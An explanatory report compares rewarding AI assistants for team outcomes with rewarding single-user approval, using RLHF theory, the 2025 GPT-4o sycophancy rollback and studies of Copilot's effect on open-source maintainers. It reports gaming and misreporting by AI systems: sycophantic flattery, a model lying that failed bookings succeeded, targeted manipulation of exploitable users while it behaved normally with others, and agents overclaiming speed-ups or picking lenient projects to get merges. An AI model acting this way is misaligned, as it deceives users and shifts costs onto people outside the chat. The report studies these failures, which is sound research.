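# Training AI assistants on team outcomes instead of single-user approval

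## How assistants are rewarded and whom the reward leaves out

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft documents and carry out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting one word fragment after another. After the first stage of training, the model only continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, much of which uses rewards. The model produces replies, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

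AI assistants are often trained with an approval reward, a score based on one person's opinion of one reply. That person may be a user or someone the developer pays to stand in for users. But replies also reach people who did not rate them, such as a manager who receives a report or a reviewer who checks code. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. An approval reward leaves externalities out unless the rater happens to think of them. One alternative is to reward the assistant for a team outcome, a result that belongs to a group, such as a correct joint decision or the total time everyone spends on a project.

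### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to train an assistant on people's approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the language model on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers instead of rambling. Next, the model writes two replies to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. The developers use many of these judgments to train a second model, called the reward model. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to score higher. Lambert says comparisons work well because telling a good answer from a bad one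 is far easier than writing a good one.

The reward model gives each reply a number, r. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two of these numbers into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))
```

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A leads by 2. Fitting the reward model adjusts it to give high probabilities to the replies that people chose, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the comparisons.

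In the last stage, the training algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the assistant's distance from its starting point. Lambert derives that, in the ideal result, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score. The smaller β is, the more the reward can change the assistant.

Developers limit how far training pursues the reward model's score because the score is only a proxy for the quality they want. Goodhart's law is often put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the score can keep rising while the actual quality of the replies peaks and then declines. Lambert reproduces a 2022 test of this in which Anthropic researchers split one set of human preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained an assistant against only one of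 them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer raised the score on the other. Both reward models estimated human approval, so the test doesn't measure any gap between approval and real benefit, which would be a further source of error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) similarly concludes from economic theory that RLHF raises welfare when its objective is stable and well aligned, but can amplify error when the learned reward departs from true quality.

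The formula refers only to the person who compares the replies. Thousands of raters may contribute, but each judgment records what one reader thinks of one reply, so pooling them does not account for everyone a reply affects. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, calls the wider pattern a "single-user assumption". Standard chat formats have one "user" role for all human input, and preference training commonly reduces feedback to one objective instead of representing several people with different aims and authority. The review distinguishes a principal, whose instructions and interests the assistant should serve, from a non-user, who never operates the assistant but still encounters its output. A colleague who receives an AI-written report is a non-user.

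### Whose result, when, and of what kind

"Team outcomes instead of user approval" sounds like a single change. It actually bundles three decisions about the reward:

- **Whose interests count:** one person's, or several people's.
- **When to measure:** after the turn (a single message), after the episode (the whole conversation or task), or some time later.
- **What to measure:** an opinion, such as a rating, or an event, such as a test passing or a colleague accepting the work.

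A developer can change any of these without changing the others. For example, having two colleagues rate each reply on the spot along with the user changes only whose interests count, while having the user give the same rating a week later changes only the timing. Developers have already made large-scale changes to what they measure. RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training, and Lambert describes another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for instance, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This bases the reward on a verified result instead of an opinion, but the reward still comes right after the reply and doesn't reflect the interests of anyone but the user.

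A reward that is measured later, or that records an event instead of an opinion, can easily be mistaken for one that takes more people into account. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several signals that a chatbot company might use for training, including whether a user comes back the next day. That signal is a delayed event, but it concerns only the user. If a company replaced thumbs-up ratings with "the project shipped on time", it would be measuring later, recording an event instead of an opinion, and counting people besides the user. If its assistant then improved, the company could not tell which of these changes had helped.

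### Two drafts of one report

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a report that two colleagues will work from. Draft 1 is polished but glosses over missing information. The user rates it 0.9 out of 1 and saves 30 minutes, but each colleague loses 25 minutes dealing with the gaps. Draft 2 is shorter and marks where information is missing. The user rates it 0.7 and saves 15 minutes, and each colleague loses 5. The team meets its deadline either way.

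| Measure | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's rating | 0.9 | 0.7 | Draft 1 |
| User's own time | 30 min saved | 15 min saved | Draft 1 |
| Colleagues' time | 50 min lost | 10 min lost | Draft 2 |
| Total team time | 20 min lost | 5 min saved | Draft 2 |
| Deadline met | Yes | Yes | Neither |

If the reward is the user's rating, the two drafts start out equally likely, and β is 0.1, the formula for the ideal result makes draft 1 more likely than draft 2 by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. Training on total team time instead makes draft 2 more likely. Training on whether the team met the deadline leaves the odds between the drafts unchanged, because both earn the same score. Meeting the deadline is a team outcome, but it is too coarse a measure to separate these drafts. Over hundreds of projects, drafts like the first might cause a few more missed deadlines, but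 the trainer would then have to trace each miss back to a draft, which is the problem of credit assignment.

The user's own minutes, in the second row, are an event recorded after the user has put the draft to use, yet they favour draft 1 just as the rating does. In this example, better facts about the user do not help. Counting the colleagues' minutes reverses the choice, and they need not count as much as the user's. If a colleague's minute weighs w times as much as the user's, draft 1 scores 30 − 50w and draft 2 scores 15 − 10w. The two tie at w = 0.375, and draft 2 wins at any higher weight.

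Goodhart's law also applies to total team time. A draft so uninviting that no colleague opens it takes none of their time, so an assistant trained strongly enough to save team time could end up writing drafts like that.

Researchers coined the term "workslop" for AI-made work that looks good but does little to advance the task, much like draft 1. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had come across it in the past month (Fortune, 2025). Recipients estimated that each incident took an average of two hours to resolve, according to Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*. These estimates fill in the colleagues' row of the table but not the user's, so they show that workslop takes up colleagues' time but not whether the team as a whole ends up worse off.

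### The case for looking past the user

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models for human well-being, makes the general argument for change. It points out that commercial training and testing aim to satisfy each user separately, and that effects on groups are checked, if at all, only in later audits. A system can then be the best available for every user in the moment and still erode the facts people share, amplify polarisation, or systematically challenge some groups and flatter others. Individual ratings don't capture these effects, so collecting more ratings would not reveal them.

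A parallel argument about time is that a reward that scores one turn at a time never penalises harm that builds up over many turns. For example, a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals may get a comforting answer each time. No single answer is wrong, but over weeks the answers can delay an honest look at the situation.

The best evidence that users' approval can conflict with other people's interests comes from research on personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants read a dilemma in which most people had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong, and then read an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the majority. In the second, participants discussed a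 real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be flattering or not. In both, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. But those who received them were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person less often. The researchers measured intentions and heard only from the participants, so although the friend or partner may plausibly have ended up worse off, nobody checked.

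*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tracked what happened to a bystander when an assistant helped someone else in the same space, using simulations of simple grid-shaped worlds. Helping the user eroded the bystander's agency in between 27% and 96% of the generated worlds. That share depended strongly on the assistant's objective and capability, not only on the layout of the world. This supports the idea that the choice of reward matters, but it gives no estimate of how often real assistants erode bystanders' agency.

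Anderson and colleagues ask only that providers offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. They consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for coding, summarisation and many other productivity tasks, because people can judge success immediately. The example of the two drafts somewhat weakens the case for that exemption. Writing a report is a productivity task, but the user's immediate judgement was wrong from the team's point of view, because the draft later made work for someone else. Studies of actual workplaces would be needed to show how common such cases are.

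### The case for approval

Two advantages of using approval are speed and price. A rating takes moments, whereas measuring team time for a single report would require someone to log three people's work, perhaps over several days. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the cost of an AI model's imitation of one at under a cent.

Approval data is also plentiful. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Users do this for only about 0.1% of messages, but the chatbot has so much traffic that the team could still assemble a training set of a million examples, with the share of hearts raised to 10%.

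Users give hearts to individual replies, so a model can learn which features of a reply attract them. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta then measured in how often real users gave hearts. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model. Team outcomes present the same difficulty and also involve more people.

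Hearts come from the person the assistant is serving, not from a hired annotator guessing at what users want. They also seem to reflect more than a passing mood, since a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts a user gave on the first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This is a correlation, and a user who keeps coming back is not necessarily better off. Relying on the user also spares coworkers from having their work monitored to train somebody else's assistant. Anderson and colleagues accept a version of this worry, conceding that follow-up measurement is difficult and has to protect privacy. Counting only the user also lets a developer put off deciding how to combine several people's preferences when they conflict.

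The same experiments also show the limits of training for approval. Han and colleagues trained the chatbot with two different weights on hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts under both weights, but helpfulness fell more under the higher one. When optimized too heavily for hearts, the model began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

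Another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), found the same weakness in thumbs-up ratings. Models that predicted users' thumbs ranked versions of the chatbot largely as the project's ordinary reward model did, but they worked badly as direct training targets. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asked a clarifying question and give it for the final answer, so the predicted thumbs favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also gave thumbs-ups when saying thanks and goodbye at the end of a chat, which rewarded flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because of the same fault. The Meta team kept the thumbs as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies but did not train on them directly.

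## The 2025 GPT-4o update: thumbs ratings used as a reward

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model that people use through ChatGPT, and it started withdrawing the update the following Monday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI explained the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and a much fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

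The reward for this update included users' ratings, so the update is an obvious test of how training on approval affects an assistant. It is harder to say how large a part the ratings played.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats). Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

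OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the update's changes may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably amplified the shift. OpenAI still called the rating signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly.

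OpenAI's account doesn't support Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025), which traced the problem to the thumbs buttons alone. Outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused, because OpenAI didn't publish how heavily it weighted each reward or results for a version trained without the ratings.

An invented example shows how a mostly good signal could do this. Suppose the primary reward is 0.6 for a candid reply and 0.5 for a flattering one, while a score based on thumbs ratings is 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.8 for the flattering one. If the total is the primary reward plus w times the thumbs score, the candid reply scores higher only if w is below one third. On prompts where both scores favour the same reply, raising w does no harm and may help the model avoid broken answers. A developer who looked only at average quality could therefore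 see an improvement while the model was getting worse at telling people they were wrong.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But this test was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in them.

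None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, so this feedback probably helped reveal the problem as well as cause it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour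 problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good.

### How ratings turn into flattery

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced a more extreme version of this failure about half a year earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, the user asks for a ticket and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The simulated users tended to mark down replies that mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted to hear that.

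In the therapy-like chats, the most worrying result came when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from cues in their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

These experiments involved no real people, and the researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted deception, but not how often it would. The cases publicly reported since then have been milder. GPT-4o flattered users, and Han and colleagues saw needless goodbyes when Meta gave heart reactions too much weight in training. This is only weakly reassuring, because a fault that appeared with one user in fifty would be easy to miss.

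Later work has made the mechanism clearer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let p be the share of replies that agree with the user before training, and let β be, as before, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training is light (β is large), their result comes to:

```
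rise in p ≈ (1/β) × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)
```

With p at 0.5, β at 1 and a reward gap of 0.2, agreement rises by about five percentage points. If the model initially almost never agrees with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and light training hardly changes how often it agrees. Under heavier training, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can matter more than the averages.

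To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each factual question in a set and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. A larger N made the chosen reply more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. Training on preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, which fits OpenAI's description of one reward limiting the sycophancy that another increased.

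### Quarrels with people outside the chat

Most of the harm described so far falls on the user, but in the personal quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, it could also affect someone outside the chat. They added an experiment for the version that *Science* published in March 2026, for a total of three experiments with 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes taken from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed real conflicts in eight rounds of live chat. For the chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something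 about themselves.

| Experiment | Participants | Willingness to repair, flattering vs. critical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 10% lower |

As before, participants preferred the flattering replies, rating their quality up to 15% higher. Those with imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. In the new experiment, shown in the middle row, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants thought less of the advice when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

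The size of these effects is uncertain because the study had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared a reply that endorsed the user with one that condemned the user. A balanced reply might fall between the two in its ratings and effects. Also, nobody knew who was really at fault in the live chats, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

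The same study found that 11 widely used models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 forum posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. One of the 11 was a GPT-4o version from November 2024, so the problem did not begin with the April update.

### Long-term satisfaction as a remedy

In its first post, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That changes when the reward is measured, but it still counts only the user's satisfaction. If the user asks about a quarrel with a friend or partner, that other person doesn't get to rate the reply. OpenAI was also exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, which could bring in other people's views, though not necessarily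 those of the people a particular reply affects.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that by August the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. One sign of usefulness it watches is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Flattery may well increase return visits too. In two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, including the live chats, participants who received flattering replies rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions, though these too were only stated intentions.

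Waiting should help when users find out for themselves that the advice was bad. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to study more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values, or in which Claude took over a personal decision, for example by scripting messages to a partner. But the share was well below average where there were signs that the user had acted on such a script, often with regret. Some of these users had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and then written things like "it wasn't me".

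Those users had learned how the other person reacted, so their ratings carried some information about someone outside the chat. This supports OpenAI's remedy, and also collecting feedback after the consequences are known. But later feedback helps only if the user learns of the consequences. People who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-ups than average, presumably because they hadn't noticed. The data are observational, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same users would have rated a different reply.

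A rating can also be too early even if the user has already acted. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the assistant after deciding. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, but it does show that ratings must be collected late enough for the harm to appear.

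### Better raters and counterweights

One could reply that none of this requires measuring team outcomes. If users are poor judges of advice about themselves, a developer could ask someone else to judge it, or add a reward that discourages flattery.

There is a plausible argument for using raters other than the user. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, suggested after the GPT-4o episode that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the reply. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that a user who holds a mistaken belief will favour the reply that repeats it, whereas a separate rater may not share the mistake, but they did not test this. Williams and colleagues point out that a hired rater is also harder to manipulate, because the model usually knows nothing about that person. In the quarrel study, the models backed people about half the time when forum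 readers with no stake in the disputes had ruled against them.

A result from Anthropic suggests that better preference data might not be enough. Sharma and colleagues took a standard preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing by the model's scores made replies that did this neither much more nor much less common. The model didn't strongly favour these replies, whereas users' thumbs ratings seemed to, but it didn't correct the behaviour either.

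The evidence for counterweights is stronger. While training GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main chat model's sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages was 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The two models differed in other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole reduction. Still, the reduction was large, and OpenAI achieved it without measuring outcomes for any group.

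Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest correction that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. It subtracts just enough from the reward for replies that agree with a user's false belief to keep such agreement from rising during training. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect one may learn to exploit its errors. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues had an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking at all. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much in the therapy-like chats, even at up to 75% of the training data.

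The reply is mostly right about sycophancy, which a counterweight can greatly reduce. OpenAI measured only the model's responses, so we don't know whether a counterweight also helps the people users quarrel with. It probably helps somewhat, because the less flattering responses in the quarrel study mentioned the other person more often.

Both fixes are limited to what a rater or a sycophancy score can detect from the conversation alone. An account of a quarrel often contains enough for a sensible outsider to notice that the user behaved badly, but a report for colleagues may not show whether it gives them what they need. The polished draft in the earlier example flattered nobody, and a rater would have had to know what the two colleagues needed from it to mark it down. A developer could add a penalty for that fault too, but would first have to discover it, probably by looking at what happens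 to colleagues. This is a good reason to use team outcomes as a test. The case for using them as the reward is weaker, because none of these studies trained one model on a team outcome and another on approval with a counterweight, then compared how well they treated other people.

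## Open-source projects after GitHub Copilot: faster contributors, busier reviewers

Open-source software is a good place to study how AI assistants affect their users' colleagues, because much of the work is public. Anyone can read a project's code and propose changes to it. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, records who proposed each change, who reviewed it and how long the review took.

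A contributor saves work in steps called commits, then bundles them into a pull request, a request that the project adopt the change. A maintainer, who has authority over the project's main code, reads it and either merges the change into the project, rejects it or asks for revisions. A small core of experienced developers usually does most of this reviewing, often unpaid, on top of writing code. Occasional contributors can submit a change and move on, but the core developers have to keep the code working afterwards.

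### The first year of Copilot

GitHub Copilot began as a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub released a preview in June 2021 that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) used this limit to estimate Copilot's effects. They compared projects in the supported languages with projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, from July 2020 to July 2022, and attributed any larger rise in activity in the supported languages to Copilot. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without Copilot.

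The sample was 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, whose employees were among the most likely to have early access. In the supported languages, contributors added 17.7% more lines of code and submitted 4.3% more pull requests than expected from the comparison. Rework (commits added to a pull request after submission) also rose, by 2.4% even after the researchers adjusted for the larger number of pull requests, and the gap tended to widen over the year.

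Xu and colleagues also followed 1,699 individual contributors, whom they sorted into quartiles by number of commits before the preview. They call the top quartile core contributors.

| Earlier activity | Commits | Pull requests submitted | Pull requests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
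| Top quarter (core) | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

The least active contributors gained the most, while core contributors made fewer commits and reviewed more pull requests. Core contributors had reviewed an average of 166 pull requests a year, and this rose by about ten. The evidence for that increase is weak (p = 0.086), since a difference at least this large would appear about 9% of the time if Copilot had no effect. There is firmer evidence that they reviewed pull requests in about 5% more projects.

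The fall in core contributors' commits is statistically clear but hard to interpret. They did not submit fewer pull requests, so they may partly have been grouping their work into fewer, larger commits. Some of the fall could also be a return to normal, because people who land in the top quarter after an unusually busy year tend to do less the next year, and people in the bottom quarter tend to do more. Comparing core contributors only with core contributors in the other languages would cancel this out, but the study's main equation does not clearly make that comparison. The study also had no data on who was using Copilot.

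Song, Agarwal and Wen used GitHub's usage records in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*. They found that Copilot use raised projects' code contributions by 5.9% and was associated with an 8% rise in coordination time. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* that open-source developers with access to Copilot shifted towards coding and away from project management. Both results can be right, because Copilot may free a maintainer to write code while contributors who have it send that maintainer more to review.

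### What the person accepting a suggestion can see

A programmer decides quickly whether to accept a suggestion, usually by checking that it looks right and does the immediate job. If it conflicts with the project's design, nobody may notice until a maintainer reviews the pull request, perhaps days later. The contributor learns of the conflict if the maintainer asks for revisions, but it is the maintainer who loses an hour to the review. Review burden is therefore an externality, like the time colleagues spent on the polished report in the earlier example.

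GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that focusing heavily on this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. Because this is measured later, it could reflect a reviewer's objection if GitHub waits long enough for the contributor to delete the offending code. It still doesn't count the time the reviewer spent finding the problem.

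### Adding an AI reviewer

If reviewing is the bottleneck, an obvious remedy is to automate some of it. GitHub released a preview of an AI reviewer in February 2025. It comments on a pull request within minutes, but a human maintainer still decides whether to merge. Three of the researchers from the first Copilot study examined the results in Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*

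The researchers treated the launch as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes some people's circumstances and not others'. The data covered about 975,000 pull requests in Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026. The researchers compared 689 maintainers who started using the AI reviewer at different times with 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each.

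Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below the comparison group's level. They also became smaller, changing 34% fewer files on average. Submissions from bots (automated accounts) kept rising. Most of the bots followed fixed rules, such as updating a component when a new version came out. AI coding agents submitted only 1.7% of all pull requests, so the study is not mainly about AI reviewing AI.

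Xu, Medappa and Tunc compared pull requests that Copilot had reviewed with a single pool of human and bot pull requests that it had not. At any given moment, maintainers were 4% more likely to merge a Copilot-reviewed pull request from a human than one from this pool, and 21.5% less likely to merge a Copilot-reviewed one from a bot. Because the pool mixes human and bot submissions, the second figure does not show that AI review delayed the bots' pull requests. Maintainers may take longer over bots' work whether or not Copilot reviews it.

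Maintainers did not control the launch date, but they did choose whether to adopt the reviewer, and some may have adopted it because they expected a busy period. Even so, the results fit the plausible explanation that quick feedback makes submitting more attractive, while each extra submission still needs a human decision. Making those decisions can use up the time saved at the first check.

In a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar bottleneck later in the development process. They combined the records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on those developers' use of AI. Successive generations of tools, up to autonomous agents, raised commits by a cumulative 180%, but the gains in released software were much smaller. They attribute this to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that extra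 AI effort is a poor substitute for human effort in this process, so speeding up coding alone yields a much less than proportional gain in finished software.

### cURL's two waves of reports

Security reports can overload maintainers just as pull requests can. cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, had paid outsiders for finding security flaws since 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was ending the payments on 31 January 2026 after a flood of worthless, largely AI-written reports. The program had rewarded a project outcome, the discovery of a real flaw, rather than anyone's opinion of how good a report looked. But senders lost almost nothing when a report was false, so with AI it made sense to submit many in the hope that one would be valid.

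The junk reports then stopped, but cURL was still overloaded. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that about 15–16% of reports were now confirmed vulnerabilities, at least matching the rate before AI, and that many more of the others identified ordinary bugs. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and he expected the overload to get worse. In June, he apologised to cURL's mailing list because security work had delayed pull requests.

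The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July. Within days they felt relieved and could return to queued pull requests and neglected code, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The pause worked without any change to people's AI tools. It may also have done harm, since good reports identify real flaws and the maintainers could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited from the delay.

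### Would a different reward have helped?

These studies measure what happened when people adopted Copilot. None compared versions of Copilot trained on different rewards, so they can't show that rewarding acceptance caused the extra reviewing. Any tool that makes contributions easier to produce could also add to reviewers' work.

A rough calculation from the first Copilot study suggests that the number of pull requests contributed more to the increase in rework than their quality did. Pull requests rose by 4.3%, and rework for a given number of pull requests rose by 2.4%. If rework otherwise grows in proportion to pull requests, total rework rose by about 6.8% (1.043 × 1.024 = 1.068). Training that restored pull requests to their earlier quality would have removed only the 2.4% increase. To cancel the whole increase, the assistant would have had to make pull requests better than they were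 before Copilot.

A reward could also affect the number of submissions. An assistant trained to save maintainers' time might check whether someone has already reported a bug, or advise a user not to submit a weak change. That would probably have helped with cURL's first wave of reports. It would have helped much less with the second, when many of the reports were worth reading but there were too many of them. Projects can also limit submissions directly, as cURL did in July, without the AI developer's cooperation.

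### Merges as a reward

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of how developers reward coding models in training, recommends using a project's automated tests as the main reward for fixing reported problems. Tests can show whether code works, but not whether a maintainer wants it or how long it takes to understand. Rewards could also use project records of whether maintainers merge a change, whether they later undo it, and how long they spend reviewing it.

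A merge makes an attractive reward because it records a decision by someone other than the user. The simplest way for an agent to game it is to choose easy work. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), an analysis of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, maintainers merged 71% of all requests but 84% of those that changed documentation. An agent could also change how it presents its work. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) found that the lengths of the description and title predicted acceptance better than most measures of the change's size. The paper's model was only moderately good at telling accepted requests from rejected ones, and the link may not be causal, but training on merges could still lead an agent to try longer descriptions.

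Maintainers can also be wrong about what they merge. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by AI agents to make software faster. They re-ran 30 merged fixes and found 18 delivered what they promised, 3 improved speed by less than claimed, and 9 gave no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs the tests didn't cover. In one case, an agent claimed an 85-fold speed-up and the maintainers merged its fix 1.1 hours after it arrived, though nobody reported re-running the measurement.

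Acceptance depended heavily on the project. Maintainers accepted 33% of the speed fixes in projects that had merged few of their other agent pull requests, and 84% in projects that had merged many. A model that could choose where to submit could therefore get more fixes merged by picking lenient projects, without writing better code.

### Reverts and review time

Counting how often maintainers revert, or undo, merged changes would catch some of these mistakes. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) tracked merged changes for 90 days. Maintainers reverted 11.5% of changes by humans, 6.1% by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% by Devin, another coding agent. The agents may have received different kinds of tasks, so the gap between their revert rates can't be attributed to quality alone.

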